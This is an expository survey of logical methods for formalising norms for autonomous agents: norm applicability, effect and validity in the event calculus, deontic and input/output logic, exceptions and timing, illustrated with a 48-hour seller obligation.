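# Norm applicability, norm effect and norm validity: three problems in formalising norms for autonomous agents

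## The three problems, where they come from and the concepts they need

A norm is a general rule about what agents must, must not or may do when some condition holds. Statutes, contracts and the terms of an online marketplace consist largely of norms. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have translated such rules into formal logic so that a program can work out from a record of events who owes what to whom. *Formalizing Legislation in the Event Calculus* (Di Bello, 2007) describes the most famous early attempt as a 1986 version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can query. People who draft laws can use such a program to check a text for contradictions or find out what it implies for a particular person.

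A second reason to formalise norms comes from software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, for instance by buying and selling. *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Artikis and Sergot, deals with open systems, in which parties with competing interests build the agents and nobody has access to another agent's internal state. These agents may break the rules by accident or on purpose, so the system's designers have to specify what each agent ought to do separately from what it will do.

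Anyone who expresses a norm in logic has to settle when its condition must hold, what it then requires, and whether it belongs to the law at that time. These problems are usually called norm applicability, norm effect and norm validity.

### One rule, three questions

*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2018) discusses a rule of an electronic institution, an online environment with its own rules for the agents that trade there. A seller agent must supply an order within 48 hours of receiving the acknowledgement of payment. Suppose the acknowledgement reaches the seller at 10:00 on Monday.

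For the duty to arise, the acknowledgement has to arrive, and arriving once is enough. Other conditions last for a while. Akinkunmi and Babalola give the example of a ban on parking from the moment it starts raining until 15 minutes after the rain, where a program needs both the start and the end of the rain to work out the period of the ban. Norm applicability is the question of when a norm's condition must hold for its effect to follow. (Lawyers also call a rule "applicable" when it covers a given person or case, which is a different matter.)

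Norm effect is what a norm brings about once its condition holds, usually an obligation or prohibition on an agent. Here, once the acknowledgement arrives, the seller must supply the order by 10:00 on Wednesday. A full account of this effect includes the agent who bears the duty, the action and the deadline.

Now suppose the institution had repealed the rule on the previous Friday. The acknowledgement still arrives, and the wording of the old rule still fits it, but the seller owes nothing under that rule. Norm validity means that a norm belongs to a given body of norms at a given time. It does not depend on whether the norm is fair or wise, and it is unrelated to the validity of an argument in logic.

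Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, write rules in a form that gives each question a time of its own:

(a : t ⇒ b : t′) : t″

The condition a holds at t, the effect b holds at t′, and the whole rule is in force at t″. "In force" here describes the rule, and t″ comes closest to validity. The arrow marks a defeasible rule, one whose conclusion stands unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. For the seller, t is 10:00 on Monday, t′ ranges over the following 48 hours, and t″ must be a time at which the institution's rule book contains the rule.

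These times are easy to get wrong. Akinkunmi and Babalola write the 48-hour rule as Pay-ack(o) : t ⇒ Obl(supply(o)) : t + 48, in a similar notation taken from a 2005 paper by Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor. Read literally, the formula makes the supply obligatory at t + 48, on Wednesday morning, when the time allowed has just run out, and creates no duty on Monday or Tuesday. As people understand the rule, the duty begins with the acknowledgement and has a deadline at t + 48.

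### From 1999 to 2018

The division goes back to a conference paper by Hernandez Marin and Sartor (1999), *Time and norms*, which formalised norms in the event calculus, a logic of events and their lasting consequences. Akinkunmi and Babalola report that Artikis (2003), in a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, observed that the paper focused on three major issues: norm applicability, norm effect and norm validity. They cite the thesis, *Executable specification of open norm-governed computational systems*, under a slightly different title. It seems safest to treat the three issues as Artikis's reading of the paper, not as headings that Hernandez Marin and Sartor chose themselves.

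There is reason for caution, because Akinkunmi and Babalola also attribute a longer list to the 1999 paper. Their introduction gives four properties of a norm: applicability, condition, effect and validity. In this list, the condition is the situation that calls for the effect, and applicability is the time at which that situation must hold. The list of three also covers the condition, but within the definition of applicability, as the thing whose time is in question. One can read the longer list as the parts of a norm and the shorter one as the problems in formalising it. For example, "payment acknowledged" is a part of the seller's rule, and it becomes a problem only when someone has to state when it must be true.

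The two passages also define effect differently. In the list of four, the effect is an obligation or a prohibition, while in the list of three it is the action that the agent should take or avoid. The obligation is the better choice. On Monday afternoon the seller has a duty to supply but has supplied nothing. If the effect were the supply itself, the norm would have had no effect so far, and it would never have one if the seller never delivered. A seller who broke the norm would then look like one to whom it had never applied.

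### Conduct, qualification and violation

The 48-hour rule is a norm of conduct, which sets out how an ideal agent behaves in given circumstances. A real agent may behave otherwise. Akinkunmi and Babalola take this term and its counterpart, the qualification norm, from a 1990 survey by Marek Sergot. A qualification norm defines legal properties and relationships. Di Bello gives an example from a simplified version of the Italian citizenship law, under which the child of an Italian national is also an Italian citizen. Nobody can disobey that rule, because it depends on whether a child meets the description, not on what the child does.

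A formaliser can move a rule across this line, but doing so changes the rule's content. Akinkunmi and Babalola take the former British rule that anyone born in the UK becomes a citizen and write it as an obligation on Her Majesty's Government to grant that person citizenship. The government can now break the rule by refusing. This translation changes the rule's effect from a status to a duty. A baby whom the authorities overlook is still a citizen under the original wording, but under the translation the government only owes her citizenship. Applicability and validity raise much the same questions for both versions, since one still has to ask when the birth took place and whether the rule was law at the time.

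In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn give a working definition of an obligation as a situation, act or course of action to which someone is legally bound. Failure to achieve or perform it results in a violation. A prohibition binds someone to avoid a course of action. Hashmi and colleagues treat it as an obligation not to do something, so whatever they prove about obligations also covers prohibitions. Nobody can violate a permission. If the institution permits the seller to use a courier, for example, a seller who goes to the post office has not violated that permission or anything else. Permissions still help to check behaviour, because they help to establish that there is no obligation or prohibition to the contrary. Akinkunmi and Babalola define permission to do something as the negation of a prohibition on doing it, and permission not to do it as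 the negation of an obligation to do it.

Akinkunmi and Babalola define a violation as an agent's failure to carry out the norm's effect within the time that the norm sets relative to its condition. They add that an invalid norm cannot be violated, so their axioms for detecting violations also check validity. A program that finds the order still missing at 10:01 on Wednesday must therefore confirm that an acknowledgement arrived on Monday at 10:00 and that the 48-hour rule was part of the rule book before it reports a violation by the seller.

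### External time and internal time

That accusation involves two intervals. Akinkunmi and Babalola call the interval during which a norm is valid its external time, a term they take from the 1999 paper. Internal time is the interval within which the norm requires or forbids the action. If the institution adopts the 48-hour rule at the start of January and repeals it at midnight on 31 December, the rule's external time is that year. The internal time for Monday's order runs from 10:00 on Monday to 10:00 on Wednesday, and each further order has its own internal time.

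Akinkunmi and Babalola illustrate internal and external time with a 2001 formalism by Stratulat and colleagues. In that formalism, an obligation consists of an agent, a type of action and an interval k for performing it, and the obligation holds during another interval j. Akinkunmi and Babalola identify k with internal time and j with external time, and suggest that k should presumably lie inside j.

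The identification works for that formalism because the formalism contains no general rule behind the obligation. One of its norms obliges a taxpayer to pay within the first 31 days of the year. Only the date triggers this norm, and the norm and the obligation are practically one object. Akinkunmi and Babalola call such norms low-level. They call a norm high-level when it describes the condition that triggers its effect, as the 48-hour rule does. The identification fails for high-level norms because the rule and the obligation can last for different periods. The 48-hour rule is valid for a year, while the seller's obligation over one order may last a day.

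The internal time also doesn't have to fall entirely inside the external time. Suppose an acknowledgement arrives at 23:00 on 31 December, an hour before the rule is repealed. Forty-seven of the seller's 48 hours then fall after the repeal. Whether the seller must still deliver depends on the institution's law on repeal, not on the definitions of the two intervals.

### The event calculus on the 48-hour rule

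To compute any of this, a program needs a theory of how facts start and stop being true. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed the event calculus for that purpose in 1986. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, a retrospective on his work, calls it a seminal contribution to artificial intelligence. The calculus has events, which happen at a point in time, and fluents, which are facts that can hold at one time and not at another. For example, the acknowledgement of payment is an event, and the seller's obligation is a fluent.

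The guiding idea is inertia, meaning that a fluent, once started, holds until an event ends it. Di Bello argues that legal changes follow more or less the same pattern as physical ones. A tree planted in 1990 is still in the ground in 2005 if nobody uproots it before 2006, and a person who acquires citizenship remains a citizen until an event ends that citizenship.

In the version that Artikis and Sergot use, with the notation slightly simplified, the core of the theory is a pair of axioms:

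```
holdsAt(F, T)     ←  happens(E, T′), initiates(E, F, T′),
                     T′ < T, not broken(F, T′, T)

broken(F, T1, T3) ←  happens(E, T2), terminates(E, F, T2),
                     T1 ≤ T2, T2 < T3
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". A fluent F holds at time T if an event started it at some earlier time T′ and no event has ended it since. "Not" is negation as failure, which means the program treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it. If the record contains no event that ended the fluent, the program concludes that none occurred. A similar axiom covers fluents that hold from time 0.

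These axioms are the same for trees, citizens and sellers. Whatever is peculiar to the institution goes into separate statements, and two are enough to make a start on the 48-hour rule:

```
initiates(payAck(o), obl(seller, supply(o)), T)
terminates(supply(o), obl(seller, supply(o)), T)
```

Suppose the acknowledgement for order o arrives at hour 10 and the seller supplies the order at hour 40. To check whether the seller has the obligation at hour 30, the program looks for an earlier event that initiated it and finds the acknowledgement. It then tries to derive that something broke the obligation between hours 10 and 30. The only terminating event happened at hour 40, which is not less than 30, so the derivation fails, "not broken" succeeds, and the obligation holds. For hour 50, the program can derive that the obligation was broken, since 10 ≤ 40 < 50, so the obligation no longer holds.

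The end points are less intuitive. The obligation still holds at hour 40, the moment of supply, but not yet at hour 10, because the axiom requires T′ to be strictly earlier than T. Hashmi and colleagues object to this fixed start because some duties bind at the moment of the triggering event and others only after a delay.

Suppose instead that the seller never supplies the order. The obligation holds at hour 58, when the 48 hours run out, and it holds just as well at hour 59 and at hour 1,000. That is no surprise, as the number 48 appears nowhere in the two statements. The deadline has to come in as an event of its own:

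```
happens(deadline(o), T + 48) ← happens(payAck(o), T)
```

Someone must then decide whether the deadline terminates the obligation. If it does, a late seller no longer has to deliver, though the institution may impose a penalty. If it does not, the seller is in breach and still has to deliver. Either version can be written in the event calculus, and its axioms do not determine which norm effect to choose.

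### What the 1999 paper set out to repair

The statements about the seller also don't represent whether the rule is still in force. Suppose the institution repeals the 48-hour rule at hour 5. The acknowledgement still arrives at hour 10, and because the "initiates" statement covers every time T, the program derives an obligation from a rule that no longer exists. One could record the repeal as an event, but nothing in the two statements would connect it with the seller's duty.

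Di Bello credits Hernandez Marin and Sartor with observing that rules in the event calculus hold unconditionally over time, whereas an article of law may have limited validity or applicability. He notes that their solution differs from his own. Akinkunmi and Babalola say more broadly that the 1999 paper identified limitations in how Kowalski and Sergot's calculus deals with applicability, effect and validity, and presented an extension to handle them, but they do not list the limitations. The missing time limit on rules is therefore the only specific defect that these later works trace to the 1999 paper. Crediting the paper with the particular repairs that other researchers have since proposed would be a guess.

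An example Di Bello gives in the same passage shows how much a timeless rule leaves out. A law on social benefits might be valid from 1 January 2007, apply to people who met certain requirements between 1975 and 1980, and produce no effects before 2020. Two of these times are fairly easy to write down. The years 1975 to 1980 become a limit on the time variables in the if-part of the rule, and 2020 becomes a limit on the time in the then-part.

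The starting date of 2007 does not fit this treatment, because it concerns the rule as a whole and not any fact the rule mentions. Di Bello gives each article of the law a name. Enactment can then start a fluent meaning that the named article is active, and repeal can end it. On that approach, a program could still derive the seller's duty from the acknowledgement at hour 10, but it would then check whether the 48-hour rule was active, and after a repeal at hour 5 the check would fail.

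## How a norm's condition yields a duty in deontic logic

The event-calculus program for the 48-hour rule would give the same answers if the fluent `obl(seller, supply(o))` were named `x17`. Nothing in the axioms implies, for instance, that a seller who must supply the order has no duty to withhold it. Deontic logic studies such implications among obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Its standard system handles unconditional duties fairly well but conditional ones badly, which is a problem because most of the norms that anyone wants to program have a condition.

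### Two places to put the "if"

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic. Op means that p is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists three principles for it:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Op → ¬O¬p
- if p is a theorem, so is Op

By the first principle, if p is obligatory and it is obligatory that p implies q, then q is obligatory. The second rules out conflicting obligations. In the usual semantics, Op is true in a situation if p holds in every possible world acceptable by the standards of that situation. There is always at least one acceptable world.

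SDL has no symbol of its own for a conditional obligation. A formaliser has to combine O with the material conditional →, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Take the seller's rule without the 48 hours, and let a stand for "the acknowledgement arrives" and s for "the seller supplies the order". There are two candidates:

- O(a → s): it ought to be that, if the acknowledgement arrives, the seller supplies the order.
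- a → Os: if the acknowledgement arrives, it ought to be that the seller supplies the order.

O(a → s) is true when the seller supplies the order in every acceptable world where the acknowledgement arrives. But an acknowledgement that arrives in the actual world may not arrive in the acceptable ones, so a and O(a → s) together do not imply Os, the seller's duty to supply the order. Deriving that duty would also require Oa, which does not hold because nobody has a duty to buy anything.

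The formula a → Os yields Os as soon as a is true. But a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so when no acknowledgement arrives, it is also true that if the acknowledgement arrives, the seller must burn down the warehouse. O(a → s) has a similar defect. In SDL, a ban on lying about stock implies that it ought to be the case that if the seller lies, the seller burns down the warehouse.

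### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that these oddities do real damage. His example, slightly reworded, has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he lets them know he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to let them know he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises when someone breaks another obligation. A duty to refund a customer after failing to deliver is another example, so a formalism for electronic institutions cannot avoid the problem.

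Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The first sentence becomes Og and the fourth ¬g. The wording of the other two suggests O(g → t) and ¬g → O¬t. Ot follows from Og and O(g → t) by the first principle of SDL, and O¬t follows from ¬g and ¬g → O¬t by ordinary logic. By the second principle, Ot and O¬t cannot both hold, so the formalisation is inconsistent.

Moving the "if" in one or both of the middle sentences removes the contradiction, but then a sentence becomes redundant:

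| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction: Ot and O¬t |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies at once |

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) uses the paradox to lead students from SDL to a richer logic. The students work in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. It has one tool that searches for proofs and another that searches for countermodels. Students can use these tools to check whether formulas can all be true together and whether one follows from the rest.

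A stronger conditional solves only part of the problem. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, consider a version in which the conditionals hold necessarily. For Jones, they become □(g → Ot) and □(¬g → O¬t), where □ means "necessarily". The four formulas are now consistent and independent. But since Jones stays at home, O¬t follows. Together with Og, this implies that Jones goes without telling them in every acceptable world, whereas sentences 1 and 2 describe an ideal in which he goes and tells them.

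Some researchers have tried to solve the puzzle by assigning the obligations to different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* casts doubt on whether this can work in general and cites a variant, adapted from Prakken and Sergot, about a residential neighbourhood. There ought to be no dogs, and if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs, and there are dogs. The same difficulty arises even though the example involves no actions or sequence of events. Saint Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, argue that decades of work have produced no definitive solution because the paradox poses several problems at once, only one of which is how to formalise a conditional "ought".

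### Factual and deontic detachment

Many logicians concluded that conditional obligation needs its own operator. Dyadic deontic logic has a two-place operator O(q|p), read "if p, it ought to be that q". In a common semantics, O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. All three of Chisholm's norms come out true if the best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells, followed by those where he goes without telling, those where he neither goes nor tells, and finally those where he tells but does not go. However, the fact that he does not go does not yet give him a duty not to tell.

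For that, the logic needs a rule of detachment, a step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one. There are two:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

In Chisholm's example, factual detachment yields a duty not to tell, since Jones does not go. Deontic detachment yields a duty to tell, since he ought to go. Anyone who accepts both without restriction has to conclude that Jones both must and must not tell.

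Each rule also faces counterexamples on its own. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is going to kill her. By factual detachment, he has a duty to kill her gently, although he could refrain from killing her at all. Pigozzi and van der Torre take their counterexample to deontic detachment from the logician David Makinson. John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. John ought to pay, so deontic detachment obliges Peter to write a receipt before John has paid. Makinson also gives a case where deontic detachment looks right. If the text area of a manuscript is 25 by 15 cm, the font size must be 12 points, and if it is 12 points, the references must be in 10 points. An author with a text area of that size can conclude straight away that the references should be in 10 points. One difference is that a single author controls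 both font sizes, while Peter's duty depends on what John does.

Norms like the 48-hour rule need some form of factual detachment, because the duty arises from an event that nobody was obliged to bring about. A restricted form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a common compromise, lets us derive the duty only when p is settled, for instance because it is too late to change it. This works well for the seller, whose duty to supply follows once an acknowledgement has arrived, since its arrival is then settled. Suppose the institution also requires a refund for an order not supplied in time, and the deadline is hour 58. At hour 30 the refund is not yet due, because the seller can still deliver. It becomes due if the deadline passes without delivery.

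### A norm and a statement that an obligation exists

So far the formulas have stood for both norms and statements about what someone ought to do, but the two differ. The order "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false. The statement that John ought to leave the room, which philosophers call a normative proposition, is true or false depending on whether someone with authority has ordered him to leave. Logical inference is supposed to preserve truth, so if norms have no truth value, it is hard to see how there can be a logic of norms. This problem is known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

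Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) describe two responses in *Deontic Logic*. One develops a logic of imperatives. The other, mainstream response treats deontic logic as a logic of normative propositions, which are true or false relative to a body of norms. Van Berkel (2023) takes the second view in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, where a formula such as Op expresses a normative proposition and norms are the conditional rules from which one infers obligations.

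The difference matters for formalising law because a legislature can repeal a norm but not a true statement. In SDL, the closest thing to the 48-hour rule is a formula that is true or false in a world. The language has no separate object for a legislature to adopt or abolish, so it has no natural place for norm validity.

### Input/output logic

Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, keeps norms and obligations separate by construction. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007) represents a conditional norm as an ordered pair (a, x), where x is what the norm requires in condition a. The pair has no truth value, and one cannot negate it or join it to another pair with "and". A body of norms is a set N of such pairs.

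Given a set A of facts, the simplest output operation, called simple-minded output, is

out1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

where Cn(A) contains everything that follows logically from A. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the consequences of the facts, Cn(A).
2. Find every pair in N whose first member is among these consequences, and collect the second members. This gives N(Cn(A)).
3. Work out the logical consequences of what was collected.

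The result is the set of things that ought to be the case, given the norms and the facts. Step 2 amounts to factual detachment. The facts themselves do not pass into the output, so the fact that an acknowledgement has arrived does not imply that it ought to arrive. Violating a norm also does not make everything obligatory. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) compares the norm "do not kill" with a material conditional that has the same content. If someone kills, the conditional and the fact contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Input/output logic still yields only the duty not to kill and its consequences.

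Step 3 has the counterintuitive result that if the seller must supply the order, the seller must supply it or burn it, because "supply or burn" is a consequence of "supply". Ross's paradox is the same objection to SDL, illustrated with a letter that someone ought to mail.

Stronger operations allow other patterns of inference. Suppose one norm requires delivery after payment by card, another requires it after payment by bank transfer, and the record shows only that the customer paid in one of these ways. Simple-minded output (out1) yields no duty to deliver, but out2 yields one because it allows reasoning by cases. The operation out3 reuses outputs as inputs, which amounts to deontic detachment, so choosing between out1 and out3 partly means deciding how to treat cases like Peter's receipt.

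### A seller who has not delivered

Suppose the institution has two norms. If the acknowledgement has arrived (a), the seller must supply the order (s), and if the seller has not supplied it (¬s), the seller must give a refund (r). Then N = {(a, s), (¬s, r)}. The acknowledgement has arrived and the seller has not supplied the order, so A = {a, ¬s}.

Both conditions are among the consequences of A, so N(Cn(A)) = {s, r} and out1(N, A) = Cn({s, r}). The seller must therefore both supply the order and give a refund. This output is internally consistent, but it conflicts with the fact that the seller has not supplied the order. If the seller can no longer deliver, only the duty to refund is useful as advice.

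Constrained input/output logic drops just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. One looks for the largest subsets of N whose output does not contradict A:

| Norms kept | What they require | Consistent with A? |
|---|---|---|
| (a, s) and (¬s, r) | Supply and refund | No |
| (a, s) | Supply | No |
| (¬s, r) | Refund | Yes |
| None | Nothing | Yes, but the set is not maximal |

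Only {(¬s, r)} qualifies. The constrained output is Cn({r}), and the seller's one remaining duty is the refund.

The same procedure gives a sensible answer for Jones. His norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is always true, so the first norm is unconditional. With the fact ¬g, out3 produces both t and ¬t. The constraint removes (⊤, g), and only the duty not to tell remains. Pigozzi and van der Torre also check that the norms are independent. They count a norm as redundant if adding it to the others never changes the constrained output, whatever the facts, and none of the three is redundant. Input/output logic therefore meets both requirements that SDL could not meet together.

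The refund is less clearly the right answer for the seller. One minute after the acknowledgement, ¬s is already true, although the seller has nearly 48 hours left to deliver. The unconstrained output then includes a duty to refund far too early, and the constrained output also drops the duty to deliver. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that cutting the output may be right if the input is unalterably true and wrong if someone can still change it. In the seller's case, ¬s can mean either "has not delivered so far" or "did not deliver in time", and only the second should trigger a refund. Time-stamped rules can express the difference.

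Even after the deadline, a program that compares the constrained output with the facts will find no violation, because that output omits the duty to supply. Pigozzi and van der Torre call the disappearance of violated obligations the drowning problem. Steen notes that the missing obligations are, in principle, still in force. In this example, a program could find the violation by comparing the unconstrained output with the facts, and use the constrained output to tell the seller what to do now.

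The constrained output also depends on how the drafter divides the norms, though it seems that an owner's duties should not. In an example that Makinson and van der Torre adapt from Prakken and Sergot, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, and it has a dog. If the drafter writes this as one norm, the constraint removes all of it, and the owner may put up a fence. If the drafter writes two norms, one against fences and one against dogs, the ban on fences remains. To avoid this, one could split every norm into its smallest parts beforehand, but Makinson and van der Torre think this looks "suspiciously like hacking".

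Steen has implemented eight output operations, with and without constraints, in a program called rio. Earlier procedures checked whether one particular thing is obligatory, whereas rio computes a finite set of formulas from which the whole output follows. It does so by solving a series of satisfiability problems, which means checking whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. An agent in a new situation can therefore get a list of its duties without having to guess at them one at a time.

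### Where the three problems appear in a pair

Input/output logic can naturally be read in terms of the three problems, although it was not designed for that purpose. In a norm (a, x), a bears on applicability, because the facts must imply a before the norm produces anything. x bears on effect, and membership of N bears on validity. If the institution repeals the 48-hour rule, for example, (a, s) is no longer in N.

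On this reading, basic input/output logic separates the three problems but does little to solve them. It checks whether a follows from A, but A is a set of facts without dates, so the logic cannot express that the acknowledgement must arrive first and that arriving once is enough. The second member, s, specifies neither a deadline nor who has to act. Makinson acknowledges both gaps in a passage that Pigozzi and van der Torre quote, writing that "our representation of norms abstracts entirely from the question of time". The logic also leaves validity open because it takes N as given. Someone else has to decide which norms are in N on a given Monday, and changing N is a separate subject.

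Adding times to obligations would not settle that last question. Broersen and colleagues distinguish an obligation's validity time from its reference time. For example, someone may have an obligation now (validity time) to be at the dentist's tomorrow (reference time). Despite its name, validity time applies to the obligation, not to the underlying norm.

### Exceptions and priorities

A valid norm may produce no duty even when its condition holds. In Plato's *Republic*, someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, use this case to show that the norm of returning what one has borrowed holds by default, but exceptional circumstances can override it. Reasoning with such norms is nonmonotonic, meaning that learning a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

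Suppose the institution forbids sellers from supplying goods that are under a safety recall. With c for "the goods are under recall", the norms are now (a, s) and (a ∧ c, ¬s). An acknowledgement arrives for recalled goods, so A = {a, c}. The unconstrained output contains both s and ¬s, so it is inconsistent. If the seller rightly withholds the goods, a program that compares this output with the facts will report that the seller broke the 48-hour rule.

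Constraints alone do not help either. There are now two largest subsets with a consistent output, one for each norm. If the program keeps only what both subsets require (the "skeptical" option), the seller has no duty either way. If it keeps everything that either subset requires (the "credulous" option), the seller must supply the goods and must not supply them. The program needs a further principle that gives the recall rule priority.

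One such principle is specificity, by which the more specific norm defeats the more general one. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, defines exactly when one norm overrides another:

- the two norms require incompatible things;
- the condition of the overriding norm implies the condition of the other norm, but not the other way round;
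- what the overridden norm requires is compatible with the condition of the overriding norm.

The recall rule meets every requirement. Supplying and withholding are incompatible, "acknowledged and under recall" implies "acknowledged" but not conversely, and it is possible to supply goods under recall. The norms "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" also require incompatible things, and the second is more specific. But they fail the last requirement because not killing is incompatible with killing, the condition of the second norm, so "do not kill" remains in force. Parent takes this requirement from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre, and it distinguishes an exception from a contrary-to-duty norm. Someone who kills gently has still broken a rule, while a seller who withholds recalled goods has not.

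Parent's main aim is to repair the ranking of worlds that dyadic deontic logic uses. The philosopher John Horty had objected to it with an example from table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. If nobody eats with their fingers in any of the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds with asparagus, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. The logic therefore implies that you ought not to be served asparagus, merely because asparagus is an exception. Parent solves this by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. In the ranking by goodness, a world that complies with a more specific, overriding norm does not count as violating the norm it overrides. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as eating something else with a fork.

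A workable account must also keep unrelated duties in force when an exception cancels one duty. In Horty's example, you ought to put your napkin on your lap even if you are served asparagus. Likewise, a recall should cancel the duty to supply but not, say, a duty to answer the customer's messages.

Specificity does not determine which of two norms prevails when neither condition implies the other. Broersen and colleagues describe a more general remedy, a priority relation on the norms themselves that determines which norm in each pair prevails. The defeasible rules in the previous section are based on this idea.

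Piazza and Sabatini start from default logic, where a rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. The conclusion follows if the prerequisite is provable and the negation of each justification is not. For the seller, the prerequisite is a, the justification is ¬c and the conclusion is s, so the seller must supply the order unless the program can prove that there is a recall. If the drafter had put the exception into the condition, as in (a ∧ ¬c, s), the program would have to prove that there is no recall before it could derive any duty. The wording "supply the order unless the goods are under recall" fits either version, but when the record contains nothing about recalls, the program can derive the duty only from the default rule.

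The choice of justification needs care. A "normal" default uses its own conclusion as its justification, so the seller must supply the order unless it can be proved that the seller does not supply it. Sellers could then escape the norm by breaking it, which is the drowning problem again. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead translates obligations into constraints in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that searches for sets of facts satisfying given rules. Circumstances can pre-empt a constraint, which avoids Chisholm's contradiction. The paper recommends using obligations only to exclude outcomes and never to draw conclusions. That seems well suited to an agent choosing a plan, but less so to a program that has to show a seller what it owes.

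Defeat is easy to confuse with a lack of validity, because in both cases the acknowledgement arrives and no duty to supply follows. But if the next order is for goods that are not under recall, its acknowledgement creates a duty if the recall rule had only defeated the 48-hour rule, and creates none if the institution has repealed the 48-hour rule.

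## Norm applicability: when the condition must hold

Facts in input/output logic have no times attached, so they are too coarse for a rule about rain. Rain starts, continues for a while and stops. For a program to apply the rule, the rule must specify which of these triggers the norm's effect and how soon the effect follows.

### Which part of the condition counts

Suppose a condition holds from time s to time e. For an instantaneous event, like the arrival of the seller's acknowledgement, s and e are the same. To solve the applicability problem for a norm, one has to specify whether its effect depends on s, on e or on what happens throughout the interval, and then specify how to work out when the effect starts and ends.

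Akinkunmi and Babalola discuss two parking bans and a rule for a sweeping robot, which make good test cases:

| Rule | What counts | When the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| No parking between 10:00 and 17:00 | The time of day | 10:00 to 17:00 |
| No parking from the moment it starts raining until 15 minutes after the rain | The start and end of the rain | s to e + 15 minutes |
| The robot must start sweeping no later than 5 minutes after the snow stops | The end of the snow | e to e + 5 minutes |

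The second ban applies whenever it has rained at some point in the past 15 minutes. If it rains from 14:00 to 15:20, the ban lasts from 14:00 to 15:35. At 15:30 the ban still applies even though the rain has stopped, so the condition does not have to last as long as the effect.

The cases also differ in what an agent can know at the time. A driver who arrives at 15:00 can see that the ban has started but cannot tell when it will end. A formalism that cannot derive anything until it has both the start and end times of the rain is no use to that driver. The robot has no deadline until the snow stops.

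"Applicability" has a different meaning in some of this literature. In *Interactions between Normative Systems and Software Cognitive Agents*, Riveret (2008) uses "time of applicability" for the period of the effect, and generally places the time of the condition under "time of efficacy". If someone drives dangerously at time t and loses their licence from t to t + 1 year, that year is Riveret's time of applicability, which is closer to what the 1999 paper calls internal time.

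### Delays in the event calculus

In the standard event calculus, an event starts a fluent that holds from the next instant. Hashmi and colleagues give the example of people entering a mosque, who must remove their shoes at that moment, not an instant later. How much the delay matters depends partly on the length of an instant. The duty starts a second late if the program counts in seconds, but a day late if it counts in days.

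The difference is serious for a duty that lasts only one instant. A 2012 Australian telecommunications code requires a supplier to acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone. Suppose a customer phones to complain at instant 20 and the supplier acknowledges the complaint at the same instant. Under the standard axioms, the duty begins at instant 21, so the supplier acknowledged the complaint before the duty began and not while it was in force.

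Hashmi and colleagues replace `initiates` with a special event, the trigger, which has a delay N. They also introduce a separate predicate for obligations, DHoldsAt, short for "deontically holds at". In simplified notation, their axiom for the start of an obligation is:

```
dHoldsAt(O, Ts)  ←  happens(trigger(O, N), Tt),
                    Ts = Tt + N, N ≥ 0
```

The obligation O starts at Ts if its trigger happened N instants earlier. A telephone complaint has a delay of zero:

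```
happens(trigger(obl(acknowledge), 0), T)  ←
                    happens(complaint, T), holdsAt(byPhone, T)
```

When the customer rings at instant 20, the trigger also happens at 20. The delay is 0, so the duty holds at 20. The event that ends an obligation can also have a delay, which is necessary for the rain ban. The start of the rain triggers the ban with a delay of 0, and the end of the rain terminates it with a delay of 15 minutes.

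The delay parameter N fits one of the paper's examples less well. A supplier may be unable to acknowledge a complaint until all the details have arrived, so N is unknown when the complaint comes in. It seems simpler to treat the arrival of the last detail as the trigger and set N to zero. For fixed delays, the new predicate is convenient but not strictly necessary, because an auxiliary event can start the duty some time after the trigger, just as the deadline in the 48-hour rule was a separate event.

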